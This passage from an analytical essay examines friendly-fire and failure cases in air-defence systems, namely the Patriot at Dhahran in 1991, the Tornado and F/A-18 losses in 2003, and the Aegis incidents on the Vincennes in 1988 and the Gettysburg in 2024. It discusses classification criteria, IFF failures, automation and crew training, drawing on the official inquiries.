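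Saǧlam suggests that the software could have forced a restart after 15 hours, with a warning two hours beforehand. The shift would then never have passed 37.5 per cent. In Jackson's terms, this would have turned a domain assumption about how crews behave into part of the specification, which the machine could enforce. However, a forced restart could come during an attack, and Saǧlam leaves the exact timing to military experts.

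### Whether a Patriot would have hit the Scud

If Alpha Battery's software had worked, the battery could have tracked the Scud and fired. It is much less certain that this would have saved the soldiers.

During the war the Patriot had a reputation for near-perfect success. The Los Angeles Times' *Scud-Buster's Effectiveness Questioned* reports that it was praised for intercepting 45 of 47 Scuds. The article also covers testimony to Congress by Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who suggested that damage in Israel might have tripled after the Patriots arrived. Under questioning, Postol admitted that this was speculative and that the damage figures might count a broken window the same as a destroyed apartment.

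In *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the House Committee on Governmental Operations later reported little evidence that Patriots had hit more than a few Scuds, and it doubted even those hits. The Iraqis had lengthened their Scuds to increase the range, and the missiles often broke up at an altitude of 15 to 20 kilometres, so the interceptors had to find the warhead among falling debris. MacKenzie mentions an Army claim of 70 per cent success in Saudi Arabia, which critics thought much too high, but adds that even a near miss might have pushed a Scud off course.

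The dispute is hard to settle because the decision not to use recorders in Saudi Arabia left no detailed data on what happened in each engagement. The arithmetic error explains why the battery did not fire, but nobody can say how many of the 28 deaths it caused. The Patriot could also fail by firing when it should not, as it did at friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Thirty deaths out of about 1,100

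Deaths from coding errors seem to be rare. MacKenzie searched every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which computer scientists collected reports of failures, and checked the cases against official inquiries where he could. He counted about 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers worldwide up to the end of 1992:

| Main cause | Deaths | Largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Problems between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients | Three airliners lost in 1979, 1983 and 1988, with 816 deaths |
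| Physical causes, mostly radio interference | 48 | Crashes of US military helicopters, with 22 deaths (disputed) |
| Software error | 30 | Dhahran, with 28 deaths |
| Too little information to classify | 9 | None with more than two deaths |

Software errors account for less than 3 per cent of the deaths in MacKenzie's count. All but two of these deaths were at Dhahran, and the other two were the patients in Tyler. MacKenzie leaves out the second Yakima patient, apparently because that patient already had terminal cancer.

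The cancer patients in the first row were underdosed because staff kept making a manual correction after new software had made it unnecessary. For certain treatments at a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, the patient's skin was closer to the source of the beam than the standard distance, so staff had rightly reduced the dose by hand to avoid an overdose. In 1982 the hospital introduced a planning program that correctly made this adjustment itself, but nobody realised, so staff went on making it as well. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before a new system exposed the mistake in 1991.

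MacKenzie's categories are open to argument. He puts Dhahran under software error, but also writes that assumptions about how crews would use the system and the late delivery of the correction were crucial. If he had counted it as a problem between people and computers, only two deaths would remain under software error. Some people might not call the Dhahran deaths accidental, since an enemy fired the missile. But investigators may also miss software errors, because they leave no broken part in the wreckage. The newsletter relied mostly on English-language news and missed many industrial accidents. MacKenzie gives his total as 1,100, plus or minus 1,000.

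The small share of coding errors is more reliable than the total because other evidence supports it. Leveson and Turner describe the Therac-25 accidents as unusual because they involved coding errors. In most computer-related accidents they knew of, the requirements omitted something or mishandled some condition in the system's environment.

The count does not measure how dangerous software is per hour of use, because MacKenzie had no figures for how much people used each kind of system. He thought there were few deaths, despite how often software fails, because designers distrusted computers, kept them out of the most dangerous functions where they could, and added hardware interlocks and backups. If he was right, the low number of deaths depends on designers' caution, which a good safety record tends to weaken. Looking back over 30 years in *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson reported that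 where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

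## The Patriot losses of 2003: a rule too broad for its purpose

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. A clock error had kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran from firing at a missile in 1991, but the published findings on the Tornado do not mention any fault in the Patriot's code. The Tornado fitted the program's stored description of an enemy missile.

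### From radar echo to symbol

The Patriot system keeps a track, or running record, of each object its radar detects. The US Army handbook *FM 44-100-2* lists classification and identification as separate functions of the radar. Classification means working out what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification means working out whose it is.

The program classifies a track by comparing its flight profile, including its speed, height and angle of descent, with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The battery identifies the track using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), sending a radio challenge that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4.

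The two functions overlap for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions and so threaten the battery directly. A missile cannot answer an IFF challenge, so the program treats silence as one sign of a missile. A much simplified rule might be: "Label a track an anti-radiation missile if it is fast, descending towards this radar and not answering IFF."

The result appears as a symbol on the operators' screens. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. He thought the mode suited Safeguard, which was meant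 to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, where there is much more traffic and tracks are easier to misidentify.

### A Tornado on its way home

The main public account of the first loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

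The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to FlightGlobal (2004), they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery challenged the track in Mode 4 and got no answer, so the crew fired.

The stored criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests they were probably broad because the Army uses Patriots in many countries and needs them to recognise many different missiles. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that the targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet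 its engagement criteria".

A working IFF would still have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the IFF's power supply had most likely failed without any indication in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

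The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The limited communications may also be why they had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure that disabled all its IFF modes would also have stopped it from answering a Mode 1 challenge. The inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

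By its account, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as under ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but by any of them an isolated crew had little time to question the symbol.

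Everything except the Tornado's IFF did what it was supposed to do. The program applied its criteria, the battery sent its challenge, and the Tornado's crew kept to the published speeds and heights. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement (the orders stating when they could use force), which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also concluded that the crew had followed the rules, and found no negligence. The British inquiry criticised the rules themselves as not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

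In Jackson's terms, the battery relied on the domain assumption that every friendly aircraft either flies differently from an anti-radiation missile or answers IFF. Either would have been enough to protect an aircraft, but the broader the criteria for classifying a target as a missile, the more friendly aircraft depended on IFF alone.

### What tighter criteria would cost

Tighter criteria would have made the Tornado safer, but they could also make the program miss a missile that flies in an unexpected way. The figures below are invented, for a case in which 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past with failed IFF and a missed missile is as bad as a misclassified aircraft.

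| Criteria | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft misclassified | Total errors if the enemy fires 20 missiles | 200 missiles | 2,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20% | 1 | 5 | 41 | 401 |
| Medium | 5% | 8 | 9 | 18 | 108 |
| Broad | None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Narrow criteria are best if the enemy fires 20 missiles, medium ones if it fires 200, and broad ones if it fires 2,000. The program is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the number of missiles changes. If a missed missile is weighted ten times as heavily as a misclassified aircraft, medium criteria are best even against 20 missiles.

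The Iraq war was at the low end of this range. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, compared nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights and put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if the system mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, false missiles would be as common as real ones. The board also estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong engagement each time would lead to two losses on average.

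The Patriot's error rate looks high when compared with its engagements and low when compared with all coalition flights. Hawley calculates that two of 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives three of 12, or 25 per cent, by including an incident in which an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft. The Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 coalition flights. The percentages are high partly because Iraq fired so few missiles.

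Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. A program could check whether a track is following a published approach route or flying alongside an aircraft that does answer IFF. The Cove says that the other Tornado's IFF was working, and that the Patriot crew would probably have held their fire had they known the two aircraft were flying as a pair. Waiting also provides information, since an aircraft may turn or level off, but it gives a real missile time to get closer.

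### The case against blaming the rule

The Tornado's loss can also be explained mainly by missing equipment and poor planning. Several of the British inquiry's contributory factors support this view. The Tornado would probably have landed safely with a working IFF, despite the broad criteria, and the battery might have learned that the track was friendly if it had had its communications equipment. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' locations or missile range, and a different route might have kept the Tornado out of danger.

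The remedies largely followed this view. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF challenge and response after take-off, and the cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

These repairs were sensible, and some were probably quicker than changing the Patriot's software. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. So the designers of the criteria could not safely assume that nearly every friendly aircraft would answer. Better routes and radios would also have left the same broad criteria in place for the next aircraft that strayed from its route with a failed IFF.

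### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The second loss is harder to attribute to missing equipment. On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to the official summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

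These batteries were in touch with their headquarters, but this reinforced the mistake. Two Patriots use the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between a radar and a satellite, the kind that helped officers dismiss the false warnings of 1980. The second radar may even have contributed to the error. Ding explains that pulses from Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks".

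Hawley gives a different account of the order to fire. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and the first available launcher fired.

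By this account, the officer's order would have done what he meant in semi-automatic mode, but the system was in automatic mode, where readying a launcher removed the last obstacle to firing. Hawley adds that the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F/A-18 instead.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the command centre meant to fire. The official summary does not explain why the operators were fooled. Hawley's account explains more, but he had long opposed using the automatic mode. He led a separate assessment of the human factors in both losses and had access to the classified inquiries. It is also unclear whether the tactical director was disciplined. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand, but a military spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

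### Crews trained to trust the system

When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. The Army came home very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on such automation, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

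Tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. Everybody assumed that the crews would compensate, without testing whether they could. The Patriot's human-factors documents did not mention comparable accidents elsewhere, such as the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner in 1988.

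An Army inquiry quoted by Hawley described the culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." It also criticised training for consisting of "rote drills" instead of exercising judgement. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but noted that their training had not concentrated on Iraqi threats or on recognising false alarms. The two findings are compatible, because the crew could have met an Army training standard that left out the skill they needed.

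More alert operators would not have fully solved the problem. The general who asked Hawley to study the losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying vigilant for hours when almost nothing happens, and worse at suddenly taking over from a machine they have only been watching. Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have prevented many accidents, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. He blames a development process that left most user testing until it was too late to change the design.

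Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that "positive human control" requires more than a person making the final decision to fire. The person must also think about the situation instead of simply accepting the system's recommendation. By the British account, a person chose to fire at the Tornado with little to go on except the symbol. Hawley therefore argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

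The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, with eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But it found the system's largely automatic operation better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control. More operator control could do harm in a heavy attack because, as Hawley accepts, people would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot.

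### Who decides how many aircraft to risk

Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's public one gives the number of friendly aircraft that the Patriot's designers or commanders were prepared to endanger to intercept one more missile. A classified document may give a figure. If no figure exists, the balance between these risks depends on separate decisions. Engineers choose the criteria, commanders write the rules of engagement, and trainers teach crews how far to trust a symbol. Each group can reasonably expect the others to provide the caution its own decision lacks.

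Engineers can measure how often each setting goes wrong, but they cannot say how many missiles a particular enemy will fire or how much a radar crew's safety is worth compared with a pilot's. A commander responsible for both radar crews and pilots should make those judgements. In 2003 the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait commanded the Army's Patriot units. The combined headquarters in Qatar was above both, so it was the natural place to choose a setting for Iraq and record the reasons. It would have needed software with several tested settings and a way to change the setting if the enemy used a new missile. Ding thinks earlier and more regular feedback from users could have shown the designers that the criteria needed to be adaptable in this way.

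After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively put the Patriots out of action. They did not fire again during the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

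The Army also changed the Patriot's software and added checks on decisions to fire. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2006 tests of a major software upgrade, simulated losses of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

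## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

The Patriot's program classified the Tornado as a missile before the Patriot's crew decided to fire. In 1988, sailors made that judgement on US Navy cruisers equipped with the Aegis combat system. Aegis tracked every object its radar detected, and sailors in the combat information center worked out what each one was. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers held the correct data, but the crew misreported them. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose crew ejected and survived. The *Gettysburg* had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), but its identification equipment was faulty and the crew on watch did not know.

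### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The main source on the airliner's shootdown is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. Fogarty had the crew's testimony and magnetic tapes from the ship's computers.

The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time and flew towards the ship. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Navy had warned its ships to expect attacks over the holiday weekend. At 10:20 a shell jammed in one of the *Vincennes*'s two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

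A minute later the crew told headquarters that they would fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. Captain Will Rogers held fire past that point while the crew repeated their radio warnings. He fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away, roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

| Local time | What the ship's computers recorded | What some of the crew reported or later recalled |
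|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new track 47 miles away, answering IFF in Mode III with code 6760 | Mode III code 6675 |
| 10:20 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Mode II code 1100, a possible F-14 |
| 10:22 | 20 miles away at 10,000 feet and climbing | Altitude falling between 25 and 20 miles |
| 10:23 | 15 miles away at 11,000 feet and climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 10:24 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet and 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots |

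Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The tapes show the airliner climbing normally inside the correct air corridor, with its code unchanged. Testimony from the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, supported the tapes. So did the *Vincennes*'s own radio warnings to the aircraft, in which operators gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

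Fogarty traced one crew member's figure of 7,800 feet to the tapes, which showed the airliner at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea. But faulty memory cannot explain everything, because several people heard reports of a descent before Rogers fired.

### An IFF reply from the wrong place

The word "F-14" spread through the room after the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his IFF equipment as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment accepted replies only from an area set by a range gate. The symbol on his display moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed at the airfield until somebody moved it by hand.

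Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's command computers accepted an IFF reply only after matching it to a track, and they never attached this one to the airliner. The supervisor's separate indicator did not make that check.

In Jackson's terms, the supervisor relied on the domain assumption that a reply on his indicator came from the aircraft he had selected. That was true at take-off and became false as the airliner flew away from the gate. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the gate follow the selected aircraft automatically.

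Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this error mattered much. Attackers can send a civil code or none, and without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. The airliner was therefore under suspicion from the start, and somebody on the *Vincennes* had to clear it within minutes.

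### Altitude without a direction

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. A symbol marked each aircraft, with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could add a label of up to 24 characters. One operator labelled the airliner "F-14". The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to find it on a smaller console read-out, listed among numbers for range, bearing, course and speed.

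The read-out showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two, a subtraction that a computer can do easily. Between 20 miles and 10 miles, the airliner climbed from about 10,000 feet to 12,950, or about 300 feet per mile.

According to the junior operator who made most of the reports of a descent, the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Fogarty thought the operator might have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or might have confused the two numbers on his read-out. The rate is consistent with this, because if someone calls out "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" as each mile passes and listeners take the numbers for thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. But the operator testified that he had reported a falling altitude, so listeners' confusion alone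 cannot explain the error. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced of an attack, he unconsciously made the data fit that belief.

The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking them. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, issued him a letter of censure, noting that a glance at the read-out in front of him would have shown the altitude increasing. Crowe did not think the officer culpable and recommended cancelling the letter, and the secretary of defense ordered it withdrawn. Fogarty had also found that the officer's second job, relaying reports by radio to headquarters, made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently.

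An arrow beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen, showing whether it was climbing or descending, would have made checking easier. Rogers could have seen it while he was following the gunboats, without relying on anybody's memory. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" there. The arrow might not have saved the airliner, since people who misread a number under stress can also overlook an arrow, but several officers could have seen that a false report was wrong.

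The three senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have settled the matter. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's computers.

### Two numbers for one airliner

Warships in a group share their tracks over a radio data link, which in 1988 was Link 11. If two ships detect the same aircraft, each may give it its own track number, and the system must choose one when it merges their data.

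The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over the link as track 4474, but its number soon changed to 4131. The Fogarty report records the change without explaining it. The likely reason is that the two ships' tracks were merged, since the *Sides* was also tracking the airliner. The number 4474 then referred to another aircraft. At 10:22 one of the *Vincennes*'s operators called up 4474 for five seconds and got a track 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

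Anyone who asked about 4474 at that moment would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The speed suggests this may have happened, because the second aircraft's 448 knots is close to the 445 that the ship reported after the shooting, while the airliner was flying at only about 385 at missile launch. The altitude fits less well, and the published timeline gives only one altitude for the second aircraft, so it does not show whether that aircraft was descending.

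Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the link because no two objects had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have been using 4474. The tapes cannot settle this because they recorded what many operators selected on their consoles, but not what Rogers, his air-defence adviser or the tactical action officer selected.

The software could have followed its numbering rules and still caused this kind of confusion. The fault would then be in the specification, which allowed a number to be reassigned while people were still saying it aloud. One remedy would be to keep an old number out of use for several minutes and give the new number to anyone who asked for the old one.

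### What "as designed" leaves out

Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. Fogarty called its performance excellent. The tapes indicate that they were right about the radar and the computers, which tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until it fell. This finding concerns verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification.

But both men also recommended design changes. Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider the large screens and the IFF gate, and to find out why an internal voice circuit had deteriorated when too many people used it. Crowe wanted more work on the displays so that a captain could pick out crucial information. A display that never shows a false altitude meets its specification, but the Navy also needed the captain to know the altitude before he fired.

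The design also relied on assumptions about where the ship would operate. Fogarty found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were "designed primarily for the open ocean environment", where an Aegis ship can follow an approaching aircraft for a long time. In the Persian Gulf, air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and the airliner took off only 47 miles from the *Vincennes*. Crowe blamed geography for the lack of time and thought the system was not at fault. But the Navy knew the geography when it sent the ship, and Crowe defended that decision on the grounds that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm missiles.

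Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, argued that the inquiry was too narrow. Navy tradition makes the captain responsible for everything on a ship, so the investigators concentrated on whether Rogers was justified in firing, given what he had been told. Rochlin wanted to know why that information was so wrong.

Rochlin also pointed to the *Sides*, a ship with much less advanced technology, whose captain judged the same aircraft harmless. He wrote that this happened in "precisely the same circumstances", which overstates the case. The airliner was not heading for the *Sides*, and the captain gave its path as one of his reasons for judging it harmless. The *Sides* was also not manoeuvring at high speed to fight gunboats. People on both ships thought the aircraft was, or might be, civilian. Two sailors on the *Sides* recalled identifying it as a civil flight, though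 the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

The airliner's pilot might have cleared up the mistake if he had recognised that the warnings were meant for him. He probably was not listening to the civil distress frequency during the busy climb, and an airliner could not be expected to hear the military one. Most of the warnings described the aircraft by course, speed and position. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* says that only one, which the *Sides* sent 40 seconds before the launch, could not have been taken as meant for another aircraft. Fogarty proposed including the aircraft's transponder code in future warnings, a change to the script that needs no new software.

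### Friendly jets marked "unknown"

The *Gettysburg* was the air-defence commander for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of the shooting, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who retaliated sooner than expected. The ships shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

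Two F/A-18s were then returning to the carrier, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other. The *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each. The tanker's crew ejected before the first missile hit. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners to get away. Investigators found that the ship had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it.

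The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". They took the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. A jet approaching a carrier to land flies low and towards the ships, much like an anti-ship missile, so the crew may not have been able to recognise their mistake from its path alone.

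Two systems should have identified the jets. One was IFF. The other was Link 16, the successor to Link 11 for many purposes, over which friendly aircraft report their own positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists these problems:

- IFF returns on the screens were sometimes out of date.
- Replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode, sometimes did not appear.
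- IFF replies did not always match up with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.
- Some IFF tracks formed false spirals.
- Link 16 repeatedly dropped out in the days and hours before the shooting.

One Link 16 outage lasted about three hours on the evening of the shooting, according to Air Force Times. Sailors had noticed these faults but did not report them properly up the chain of command. The people on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that its helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble.

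The missing knowledge affected how an "unknown" track should be interpreted. As an invented example, suppose that ten friendly jets and one missile are approaching. If IFF identifies 99 per cent of friendly aircraft, an average of 0.1 jets will appear as unknown, so an unknown track is ten times as likely to be the missile as a jet. If IFF fails to identify half the jets, five will appear as unknown, and an unknown track is five times as likely to be a jet as the missile. An operator therefore needs to know how well IFF is working as well as what it shows. A crew who believe that every friendly aircraft has landed have even more reason to take an unknown track for an enemy.

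A display could separate these cases by marking some tracks "no reply" and others "IFF unreliable". It is not clear from the published accounts whether the *Gettysburg*'s displays did this. If the displays did not, repairing the faults would still leave the next crew without a warning when something else breaks.

### Fifty-five million dollars and fifteen training initiatives

When the Navy released the investigation, a senior officer told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. According to The War Zone, another officer said that the IFF problem, which concerned how systems worked together, was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, which exposed several faults in Aegis software that put crews at some risk. The $55 million covers all these faults,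 and the Navy has not published how much of it was spent on IFF. The second officer said the work was still under way.

In the officers' account, software was part of the cause. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), was published the same day and does not mention software or IFF. The causes it lists are a lack of joint training, cohesion in the group, and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough.

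Good evidence supports those causes too. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the carrier group. Her crew took no part in planning that day's strikes. The plan for defending the group's aircraft was not fully approved and did not reach every unit. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, the *Gettysburg*'s captain was surprised and called his superiors to object. After the first launch, somebody said over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the officer supervising the battle for the strike group gave no order to cease fire.

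Investigators blamed the captain most. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, but still judged his decision wrong. According to The War Zone, they also found that he could have understood and reduced the equipment problems and the crew's lack of proficiency. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command shared some blame for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

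If the IFF flaw existed across the fleet, it cannot alone explain why the *Gettysburg* in particular fired. Poor training cannot explain everything either, because a reliable IFF reply would probably have identified the jets even to a crew who had hardly worked with the carrier. The Navy addressed both problems, repairing the software and beginning 15 training initiatives.

### Where the system ends

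Whether "the system" failed depends on what the word includes.

| What counts as the system | *Vincennes* | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, computers and software | The recorded track was accurate | IFF and data-sharing faults |
| Also displays and controls | No altitude trend, and an IFF gate that stayed behind | "Unknown" could mean an enemy or an IFF failure |
| Also the crew | They reported a descent and did not check it | They did not know IFF was failing |
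| Also the fleet and its plans | Tools designed for the open ocean, and unclear warnings | Little time together, and faults not passed upwards |

If Aegis is defined narrowly enough to exclude its displays, it had a fault only in 2024. If the displays are included, it had a fault in both cases, and the 1988 fault was mainly one of specification. No published evidence points to a coding error on the *Vincennes*. The *Gettysburg* had software faults, but the public account doesn't show whether programmers departed from a specification or whether nobody had specified how the connected systems should work together.

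Engineers have reasons to prefer a narrow boundary. They can test a radar against a written standard much more easily than they can test a frightened crew, and a contractor cannot be responsible for how often two ships train together. A very wide boundary can also excuse everybody, because each failure can be blamed on everything else. The sailors on the *Vincennes* were responsible for reading the correct altitude, which was on their displays.

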